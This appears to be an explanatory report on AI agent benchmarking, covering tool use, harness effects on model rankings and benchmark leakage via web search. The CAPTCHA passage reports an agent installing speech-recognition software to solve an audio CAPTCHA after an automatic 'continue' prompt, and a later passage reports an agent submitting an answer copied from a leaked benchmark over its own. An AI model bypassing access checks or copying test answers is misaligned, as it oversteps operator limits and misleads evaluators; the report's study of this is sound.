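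Models still answered many of the questions without any tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without search and 73.0% with it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%. Their scores with search are about three points apart, but search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. This difference may be exaggerated, because the runs without tools used different settings for different models. For example, DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off, so its 20.4% probably understates how much it knows.

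In a second experiment, the researchers used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They removed every document that supported the right answer and kept the irrelevant and misleading ones. A model could still search and could still answer from memory, but not from evidence in the collection. All six models did worse than with no search at all, solving an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% closed-book.

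*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this collapse as a sign that agents use search to confirm their own hypotheses and struggle when they find no confirmation. The result does show that bad search results lead models away from answers they could have given, but it is less clear whether this is a fault. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, whereas the standard search prompt told them to cross-check credible and diverse sources. An agent that abandons a hunch after finding no support for it is following the search prompt, and many users would want it to.

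The search logs are better evidence. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page, and the proportion rose above 60% late in the runs. When a search did return a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. The new skill that search requires is largely noticing that a page matters and changing course, which these agents did not do well.

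### LiveBrowseComp's own questions

The new benchmark is meant to stop models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions has at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They drew the facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and discarded famous events, which models may learn quickly through later training. In one question, the model must identify WorkTime, a software product with a newly published vulnerability. The other clues are that its name matches the subject of a World Health Organization report from about three years before a solar eclipse in North America, and that its Canadian maker's name alludes to a nesting bird.

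Separate reviewers then checked each question for a second valid answer and for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary. Three people also attempted each question with web search, and the researchers dropped the question if any of them answered it correctly within 30 minutes.

Two controls support the design. With all tools removed, every model scored below 2%, so memory contributes almost nothing. To check whether the new questions were simply harder than BrowseComp's, the researchers gave both benchmarks to a new group of people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

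Eleven models then attempted both benchmarks in a common harness with web search, a page reader and Python. The table shows the six models that also took part in the sabotaged-library experiment. In its first two columns, a question counts as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The last two columns give the average score over four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | Supporting documents removed | BrowseComp with web search | LiveBrowseComp with web search |
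|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |

All eleven models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp, by 29 points on average. The abstract gives the drops as 25 to 40 points, but the paper's results range from 13.8 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. GPT-5.4 came first with 43.2%.

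Losing the help of memory plausibly explains much of the drop, but the evidence doesn't establish that it explains all of it. If it did, the models with the most closed-book knowledge should fall furthest. MiniMax M2.5 solved nearly twice as many questions closed-book as GLM 5.1, yet it lost 32.4 points, slightly less than the 34.1 that GLM 5.1 lost. All the agents also used a single search service, which *LiveBrowseComp* lists as a limitation, and recent and obscure pages may be harder to find through it.

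BrowseComp greatly overstates how well these agents find things they don't know, but it still ranks most of them in roughly the same order as the new benchmark. The paper's claim that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict the new ones is therefore also too strong. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means an identical order, is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the reshuffling comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new benchmark. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.92.

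### Code and calculation

Whether code changes what a mathematics question tests can depend on one number in the question. In an invented example, a model must count the whole numbers n from 1 to 10,000 for which n² + n + 1 is divisible by 7. Without code, it has to work out that only the remainder of n after division by 7 matters, try the seven cases, find that remainders 2 and 4 work, and count the numbers with those remainders: 2 × 1,428 + 2 = 2,858. With Python, it can test all 10,000 numbers in a one-line loop, without using remainders. If the limit is 10¹⁰⁰ instead, a loop over every number would never finish, so the question tests reasoning about remainders even for a model with Python.

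When a model can run code, a question also tests whether it can translate the problem into steps a machine can execute. Qwen3-4B struggled with this when Zhang and colleagues gave it a calculator.

On competition mathematics, strong models handle the translation well. With a sandbox, the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from below 90% to about 98% on the olympiad problems that Cheng and colleagues used. Scores this close to 100% hide differences between models. Suppose one model solves each problem with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.99, so that the second makes half as many errors. The chances of a perfect paper of 30 problems are

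0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 and 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Each model is more likely than not to score 30 out of 30, so a single paper will often show a tie. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need about 1,200 attempts from each, or forty papers.

A benchmark also reveals little about a tool's effect when the model already scores near the maximum without it. ArXivMath, which takes its problems from the abstracts of new research papers, is much harder than a school competition. On its June 2026 set, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, at 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. The model made four attempts at each of the 49 problems, so these scores correspond to 179 and 184 correct attempts out of 196. The five extra correct attempts could come from one problem that the model always solves with tools and never without them, plus one lucky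 attempt at another. Anthropic adds that the training data may include some of the abstracts, which would raise the score without tools and leave less room for tools to improve it.

Harder questions delay the problem only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a research mathematics benchmark. Problems with no upper limit on the score, like the constructions in *The Endless Exam*, avoid the ceiling.

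### Files and long texts

A model given a document in its prompt has the whole text available, and the difficulty is using all of it. If the document is a file instead, the model usually searches for words and reads the passages around them. This is an efficient way to find the rent in a 300-page lease, but it works less well if the lease calls the rent a "periodic charge", or if the question is whether any two clauses contradict each other, which no search term will reveal. A test with files therefore rewards good guesses about wording and may not measure the ability to take in a whole text.

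Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf has 100 requests with professional PDFs from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. A model grader checks each answer against a list of conditions. Anthropic tested three models first with the PDF in the prompt, then with the PDF as a file in a container with an image-cropping tool. The scores are the average share of conditions met.

| Model | PDF in the prompt | PDF as a file, with tools |
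|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% |

The order of the three models reverses exactly between the two columns, but the gap between best and worst is too small to support much of a conclusion, at 2.7 points in one column and 2.0 in the other on 100 tasks. The tools may also have affected which pages a model could read, not only how it read them. Anthropic cut off PDFs that exceeded the size limit for a prompt, so a model without tools may have lacked pages it needed from very large documents. The table does show that file access makes little difference to these models on documents short enough for a prompt.

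The format in which a model receives a file can matter more than whether it has access to the file. OfficeQA, from the data company Databricks, requires calculations from tables scattered across decades of US Treasury bulletins. On its harder subset of 133 questions, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5 at 67.1% when the documents were available as extracted text. Databricks measured Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, at 57.9% when it had to read the pages as images. The two harnesses differed in other ways, so the 9-point gap is only a rough measure of the format's effect. But extracted text removes the work of reading old printed tables, and a buyer with many scanned documents needs a model that can do that work.

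Some file collections are too large to fit in any prompt. The projects in Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase contain thousands of files, so finding the relevant ones is part of what the test measures, and the test has no closed-book version.

### Images and measurement

Image tools have the largest effects. Surge AI's Chartography has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as survival curves, wind roses, contour maps and the candlestick charts used by stock traders. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer, because some charts allow more precise readings than others. Anthropic ran three models five times each, first with only the image and then with a container that held the image file, standard programming libraries and a cropping tool.

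| Model | Image only | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 76% |

With the image alone, the model has to judge by eye where a curve lies between two marks on an axis. With tools, it can measure. It crops the axis, finds the pixel rows r₀ and r₁ of two marks with known values v₀ and v₁, finds the row r of the curve, and calculates

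v = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (r₀ − r)/(r₀ − r₁).

If the marks for 0% and 100% survival are at pixel rows 900 and 100 and the curve is at row 420, survival is 100 × 480/800 = 60%. The model still has to pick the right curve and interpret the axes, but it no longer has to estimate the curve's height by sight.

All three models made about three-quarters fewer errors, so the gap between best and worst shrank from 13.0 points to 3.2. The image-only scores mostly reflect differences in how precisely the models see, and these differences nearly disappear once code does the precise part. Anthropic also found that letting a model crop and analyse images with code can achieve the same accuracy as letting it think for longer, at a much lower cost.

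BenchCAD tests a different visual skill. The model sees a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The grader divides space into small cubes and calculates

IoU = (cubes in both parts) / (cubes in either part).

A perfect copy scores 1. If the true part is a block of 1,000 cubes and the model's block fills 800 of them and nothing else, the score is 0.8. On a random sample of 1,000 parts, Fable 5.1's score rose from 0.437 without tools to 0.843 with them, Opus 5's from 0.366 to 0.821, and Fable 5's from 0.376 to 0.675. Opus 5 is far ahead of Fable 5 with tools, although the two are almost level without them.

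Zooming in can't be the main reason for these gains. With a container, the model can run its program, draw the result, compare the drawing with the original and correct the differences as often as its budget allows, whereas without one it has to submit a program it has never run. The container therefore lets a model produce an accurate part even if it misread the original at first. The score with tools is a good measure of how well a model can rebuild parts for a workshop, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how well the model sees.

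### Whether to keep the closed-book score

Many people would drop the closed-book score because it measures models under a restriction that nobody faces at work. An analyst who needs a number from a chart enlarges the chart, and a doctor who is unsure of a dose looks it up. Fable 5.1's closed-book score of 42.6% on Chartography would badly mislead a buyer about how useful the model is with a computer. The video-meeting company Zoom, which has its own AI products to promote, makes a similar complaint in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, where it blames leaderboards that exclude tools for widespread confusion about the best results on HLE.

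A closed-book score does not measure the model alone either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 53% on HLE, nearly five points below the score Anthropic reported without tools. On 9% of the tasks, the model refused or a fallback model took over, so safeguards may explain part of the gap.

The argument for keeping closed-book scores is that they show what scores with tools hide. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score almost the same on BrowseComp with search, and only the closed-book runs show how much of each score could have come from memory. Those runs also show what a model does when it can't look something up. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, a change that web search could easily hide. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence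 Index* (2026) still reports tests of knowledge alongside tests of agents.

The objection is convincing for charts and arithmetic, where the tool does a mechanical job and few users care whether the model could manage without it. It is much weaker for search. A model's memory covers past events and well-documented subjects, so a search score that depends on memory will overstate how well the agent handles last week's news or a company's private records. The closed-book run is the easiest way to detect this, since it takes one call per question. But both runs must use the same thinking settings and the same instructions about guessing, or the difference between their scores will partly reflect those choices.

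## How much does the software around the model decide the ranking?

A harness can move every model's score a long way without changing the ranking. If switching harnesses costs each model ten points, the order stays the same. Two models swap places only if the switch suits one of them better than the other, by more than the gap between them. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. For models a and b and harnesses h and k, the difference of differences is

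D = [S(a, h) − S(b, h)] − [S(a, k) − S(b, k)].

D is zero when both models gain or lose equally from the switch. When it is not, model and harness interact.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that the gap between two leading models depended heavily on the harness. They ran 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, once each, in four harnesses that accept any developer's model. They also ran Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

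| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| The developer's own | 31 (Claude Code) | 35 (Codex) |

Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 in PI, so its margin over GPT differs by 38.1 points between the two harnesses. If the runs are independent samples, that difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so the harnesses almost certainly suit the models differently. GPT's lead in PI is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that Claude is the better model there.

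### How a harness helps or hurts a model

Sometimes runs fail because of the format of a tool call. In OpenHands, the model Kimi K3 repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of Kimi's faulty edits, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

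*Harness-Bench* documents a similar mismatch between Qwen3.8-27B and a harness called Goose. Goose has a shell and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen called tools that did not exist 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for "read" or "read_file". Other models read text files through the shell. In one task, Qwen wrote that it was using the wrong tool and then called it again. It scored 0 on that task in Goose and 0.92 in OpenCode, which has a read tool.

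Error recovery depends on whether the model gets a signal that something went wrong. In one task that Li and colleagues examined, Kimi started the image editor GIMP with a command that never finishes. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the command blocked the run until the task's 40-minute deadline, and Kimi scored 0. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the cause, checked the finished picture and passed. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, which may be one reason it does so well there.

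Automatic messages from the harness can also change a model's score. Astra attempted the same task in three harnesses, and each time it met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs off a website, and stopped to ask the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and Astra scored 0. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message telling the model to continue, after which Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and earned full marks. Many operators would prefer that the model stop and ask, even though doing so scored 0 in the other two harnesses.

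Trimming a long conversation can remove information that the model still needs. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness, the harness replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model saw it. In one repair task, the model repeatedly reread small pieces of source code and wrote no code until its 46th request. It made 67 requests in all, compared with 12 in Codex.

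Never trimming the conversation can also cause problems. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses, one of which, mini-SWE-agent, never shortens the conversation. On 45 hard tasks, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs in that harness outgrew the context window. This affected the score less than it might seem, because Qwen also failed most of the tasks where this happened in the other two harnesses.

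Limits on output length can lower a model's score more. When a Qwen response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On a larger set of 445 tasks, 34 of Qwen's OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Qwen scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could be due to chance.

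A limit on steps hurts models that work in many small steps. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several benchmarks in one harness with a limit of 20 steps. It attributes about a third of GPT-5-mini's failures, and a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's, to running out of steps.

A model's training also affects how well it does in a given harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Li and colleagues cite another in which training in a harness raised a Qwen model's score by 22.6 points in Codex, but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness built for it. Perhaps the model had already gotten most of the useful practice in Qwen Code. A harness that looks neutral may therefore be more familiar to some models than to others.

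### Ten models in seven harnesses

The latest version of *Harness-Bench* has 300 office, research and software tasks, of which 274 are general and 26 need image or other non-text input. The researchers ran the general tasks with ten models in seven harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot. Seven of the models also attempted the other 26 tasks. The researchers ran each of these combinations of task, model and harness once, making 20,454 runs in total. Every run had a limit of 150 turns, but each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of trimming the context.

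The next table covers the general tasks. The mean score includes partial credit, while the full-credit rate counts only runs that met every requirement.

| Model | Mean score, worst harness | Mean score, best harness | Full-credit rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 23.0–32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 (Nanobot) | 69.6 (Goose) | 18.6–26.6% |
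| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 20.4–26.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 22.3–35.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) | 20.1–33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 69.5 (Codex) | 25.2–29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 68.3 (Codex) | 23.7–29.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 25.2–32.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 21.5–26.6% |
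| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 17.2–33.2% |

The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses is 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen. The top place is fairly stable, since Sol comes first in six of the seven harnesses. The middle ranks change more, with Kimi third in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code. The average scores of the eight strongest models across all harnesses lie within 4.9 points of one another, which is less than the gap between the best and worst harnesses for any one of them.

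Ranking models by full-credit rate, the share of tasks they complete perfectly, changes even the top positions. In Claude Code, Sol completes 63 of the 274 tasks perfectly and ranks ninth of ten, behind the much smaller Qwen. In Hermes, it completes 88 and ranks first. A buyer who can fix small omissions might reasonably use the mean score, but one who needs finished work would look at the full-credit rate and could choose a different model and harness.

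To see which pairings do unusually well or badly, *Harness-Bench* calculates an interaction residual:

I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − Q(m, ·) − Q(·, h) + Q(·, ·).

Q(m, h) is the mean score of model m in harness h. Q(m, ·) is the model's average over all harnesses, Q(·, h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q(·, ·) is the average of everything. The residual is what remains after allowing for a generally good model and a generally good harness. For Kimi in Claude Code, it is

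60.01 − 66.03 − 65.89 + 64.95 ≈ −7.0.

Claude Code is slightly better than the average harness, so Kimi's low score there must come from the pairing or from chance. But a residual depends on which other models are included. GLM-5.3-Flash's residual in Goose is +4.6, but it falls to +1.9 without Qwen, whose very low score lowers Goose's average. The difference of differences D doesn't depend on the other models, because the averages cancel, leaving only the four scores being compared.

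*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, proposes a single figure for how much the harness matters, the harness share:

(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T.

SS_T is the total squared variation in scores, SS_H is the part due to harnesses that are better or worse for all models, and SS_MH is the part due to particular pairings of model and harness. For the general scores in *Harness-Bench*, the formula gives about 49% for all ten models, 29% without Qwen, and 69% for the eight strongest models. The share is highest for the last group because those models are close in ability. The harness's share of the variation therefore depends on which models are compared. Each combination ran only once, so these percentages also count chance variation as part of the harness effect.

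A further test suggests that many of the differences in mean score would not carry over to new tasks. *Harness-Bench* used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then checked those choices on the rest. The tailored choices changed the mean score by at most 0.14 points compared with using one harness for all models. They raised the full-credit rate by about 2.6 points, a modest but consistent gain.

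The best harness for a model can also change between benchmarks. Kimi scores 5 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex on the general tasks, but *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests scientific work, reports that Kimi does consistently better in Claude Code than in Codex. Li and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three, but the best harness for each of the other four models varied by benchmark.

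### How much can 26 tasks show?

The most striking reversals in *Harness-Bench* come from its 26 multimodal tasks. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol beats GLM-5.3-Flash by 68.4 to 52.9. In OpenClaw, it loses by 60.7 to 76.7. With the scores to two decimal places,

D = (68.38 − 52.92) − (60.73 − 76.69) = 15.46 + 15.96 = 31.42 points.

With so few tasks, each is worth up to 3.8 points, so five tasks that went from complete failure to full marks would erase either lead. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of roughly 30 points and the four sets of runs are independent, the standard error of D is 2 × 30/√26 ≈ 12 points. D is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, and each of the two leads is less than 2 standard errors from zero.

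Seven models and seven harnesses allow 21 × 21 = 441 comparisons of two models on two harnesses, and about three of them would reach this size by chance even if no interaction existed. This result would be fairly good evidence of an interaction only if someone had picked these two models and two harnesses in advance. Liu and Han similarly warn that a pass-or-fail coding test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points between harnesses only about half the time.

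Two other results weaken the case for the reversal. When only fully correct work counts, GLM-5.3-Flash leads in both harnesses, by 5 tasks to 3 in Claude Code and by 13 to 3 in OpenClaw. On the 274 general tasks, Sol leads in both, by 5.3 and 4.1 points. The general tasks differ from the image tasks, so this second result doesn't rule out a reversal on work with images, but it gives no reason to expect one elsewhere.

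Some multimodal results are too extreme to dismiss as chance. GPT-5.6 Terra beats Kimi by 42.4 points in Codex and loses by 22.4 in OpenClaw, so D is 64.8, more than five standard errors under the same assumptions. In Codex, Kimi did not reach a score of 80 on any of the 26 tasks. A technical incompatibility seems likely, in which case the Codex score is weak evidence of how well Kimi works with images.

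### Moving old benchmarks into a shared harness

Many benchmarks come with their own harness, so a model's results on two of them may differ because of the software. Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness, keeping each benchmark's tasks and criteria for success. They then compared the resulting scores with those from the original harnesses. Of the 46 scores, 24 rose and 22 fell, so the shared harness did not consistently raise or lower scores.

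Many of the score changes were large. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on database tasks. The original software required actions in a particular text format, which the model often got wrong, whereas the shared harness used structured tool calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on customer-service tasks for a shop.

The clearest reversal is on tau-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer by talking to them and changing records in a database.

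| tau-bench | GPT-4o, original → shared | GPT-3.5-Turbo, original → shared |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% → 28.7% | 20.0% → 55.7% |
| Airline | 35.2% → 44.0% | 10.8% → 38.0% |

In the retail tasks, GPT-4o goes from 41.2 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 27.0 points behind it, so D is 68.2. After reading some of the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo made short tool calls that worked immediately, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its calls or broke the format. This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o improved in the same harness on the airline tasks and stayed ahead there.

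Other things may have changed along with the harness. The original scores are published figures, so they may come from different versions of the models or of the simulated customer. Some of the other comparisons replaced live web access with stored pages. The results are strong evidence that a published score can depend heavily on the benchmark's software, but they don't show which part of the software is responsible.

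The retail results also raise doubts about the shared harness. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 55.7%, ahead of three much newer models: Gemini-3-Flash (24.4%), Qwen3-235B (31.3%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7%). Something in the shared set-up probably suits GPT-3.5-Turbo unusually well or holds the others back, since it is unlikely to be better at customer service than all three. So although all the models ran under the same conditions, the ranking can't be taken as a ranking of their ability. Zhu and colleagues present the harness as a condition that they fix and disclose, and do not claim to have removed its effects.

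### What nine benchmarks showed about accuracy and cost

The conference version of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published at ICLR 2026, uses nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Before this work, only two of them had been run in the same harness with at least four of the models the authors wanted to compare.

The team built common software to launch runs, record every model call and calculate costs. It standardises the testing while letting researchers plug in different harnesses. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000.

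On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. The paper presents this ninefold difference in cost as an effect of the harness, but the models and their prices also differ.

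The team also compared a general-purpose harness with specialised ones while keeping the model fixed, making 12 comparisons on each of two benchmarks. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, and in 11 on a small set of software repairs. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Results from a common harness can therefore understate what a model could do with better software, even if the harness works the same way for every model.

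Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. The most expensive model was among the best options for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

The team found faults in the logs that could not be seen in the scores. One harness for tau-bench's airline tasks included real test examples in its prompt, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. On AssistantBench, a web research test, the benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer if the agent found nothing, while the harness's instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. A common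 harness exposes every model to a fault like this, but the fault lowers scores most for models that report when they have found nothing.

### A common harness or each model's own?

To compare models, the research group Epoch AI recommends running them all in a standard harness, which removes one difference between them. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current models can do. It warns that tuning a harness separately for each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark.

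Liu and Han provide the best evidence that a common harness is often good enough. They repeated many of their runs unchanged to measure chance variation. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, the four models they tested ranked in the same order in all three harnesses. But those models were mostly far apart, with Claude Opus 5.5 above 93% and the weakest at about 70%. An evaluator comparing two models a few points apart can't assume their order would hold across harnesses.

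*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that when all models use the same harness, only the interaction between model and harness can distort the comparison, because any effect that is the same for every model cancels out. The paper attributes about 1% of the variation in results to this interaction and about a third to task difficulty. But even 1% can matter in a close ranking, because the interaction differs between models while task difficulty is the same for all of them.

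The main objection to a common harness is that it may fit some models badly, partly because of how it connects to them. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own programming interface than through the standard one. A harness that sent every model's requests through the standard interface would have put MiniMax at a severe disadvantage. Evaluators also have to adjust supposedly neutral software. Li and colleagues raised the output limit in OpenHands because the default for their set-up was only 16,000 tokens.

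Testing every model in the same harness removes the confound of different software, but it can introduce another, because the chosen harness may suit some models better than others. This second confound is harder to notice because the set-up looks fair.

Native harnesses avoid some of these problems, and many customers use them. A company choosing between subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex should compare the two products directly. But that comparison doesn't isolate the models, because a better model can lose if its software is weaker.

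Developers' own harnesses also do not seem to give their models a large and reliable advantage. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex gave GPT its highest score on none. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that neither product outperformed METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In Liu and Han's larger test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in other harnesses, a difference that might be due to chance.

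Another approach is to report each model's best result in any harness. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench page charts every submitted combination of model and harness, but its leaderboard lists only the best one for each model. This reduces the risk of judging a model by one bad pairing, but it favours models that people have tried in more harnesses. Suppose a model's scores across harnesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a typical figure in *Harness-Bench*. The best of two scores would be about 1.1 points above the model's average, and the best of ten about 3.1, so a model tested in ten harnesses would lead an equally good model tested in two by about 2 points.

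| Design | What a clear lead supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One common harness | The model is better in that harness | Whether it would lead in another |
| Each developer's native harness | The product is better | Whether the model or the harness is responsible |
| The best harness for each model | The model has reached a higher score | Whether the other model had as many chances |
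| Every model in several harnesses | The model is better on average, or only in certain harnesses | Whether the lead extends to untested harnesses |

Running every model in several harnesses gives the strongest support for a claim about models, because a lead that holds in all of them is unlikely to come from one favorable pairing of model and harness. However, ten models in seven harnesses require 70 sets of runs before any repeats. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to test all the models in one common harness and then only the closest rivals in two or three others. If the order changes between harnesses, the evaluator should report which model leads in each one instead of declaring an overall winner. A buyer who has already chosen a harness needs only the comparison in that harness, on tasks like their own.

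## How often does the model find the benchmark's answers on the web?

Many benchmarks are public, so an agent that searches the live web may come across the questions it is working on and their answers. In two audits of research agents, this usually happened for fewer than 10% of the questions. But the rate depends heavily on the benchmark and the search engine. It reached 24% on one set of medical exam questions and 60% for one commercial system.

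### Leaks during the test and leaks into training

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, defines search-time contamination as a search that returns clues to an answer because the retrieved material derives from the benchmark itself, such as a web copy of the question with its answer. A textbook chapter about the disease in a question does not count, because a test with search is supposed to reward finding and using such pages.

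Search-time contamination differs from leakage into training data. A model that saw the answers in training may recall them without any tools, so its closed-book score rises too. Search-time contamination affects only runs with web access, but it can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed, as CAISI points out.

A leak during the test is easier to investigate because the transcript may show which page the agent opened and what it did next. In one of the Scale AI runs, an agent worked out its own answer, found a copy of the benchmark, noticed that the two answers differed and submitted the copied one. The same experiment might give a lower rate today, because Han and colleagues asked for the removal of several copies they had found.

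### Scale AI's count on three benchmarks

Han and colleagues tested three research agents from the search company Perplexity, whose software lets a tester block particular sites. They used HLE, the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. They looked for copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Users need permission to view the official copies of HLE and GPQA there, but anyone with permission can upload an open copy.

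The agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions. These rates are approximate because the detector flagged any Hugging Face address that contained a short form of the benchmark's name. For HLE the short form was "hle", which also occurs in "athlete", so the detector could flag unrelated pages. It also missed all copies on other sites.

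On HLE, one agent scored more than 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the rest, and another scored about 20 points higher. To check whether those questions were just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and tested the agents on them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is percentage points or a relative change, but points are more likely because its chart plots differences in accuracy.

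Either way, the overall score barely moves. For an agent with 3.4% of its questions affected, a loss of 15 points on those questions changes the total by

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

If the 15% were a relative drop and the agent had answered 40% of the affected questions correctly, its score on those questions would fall by 6 points and its total score by 0.2 points. Half a point rarely matters, but it is more than the 0.2-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on HLE with tools.

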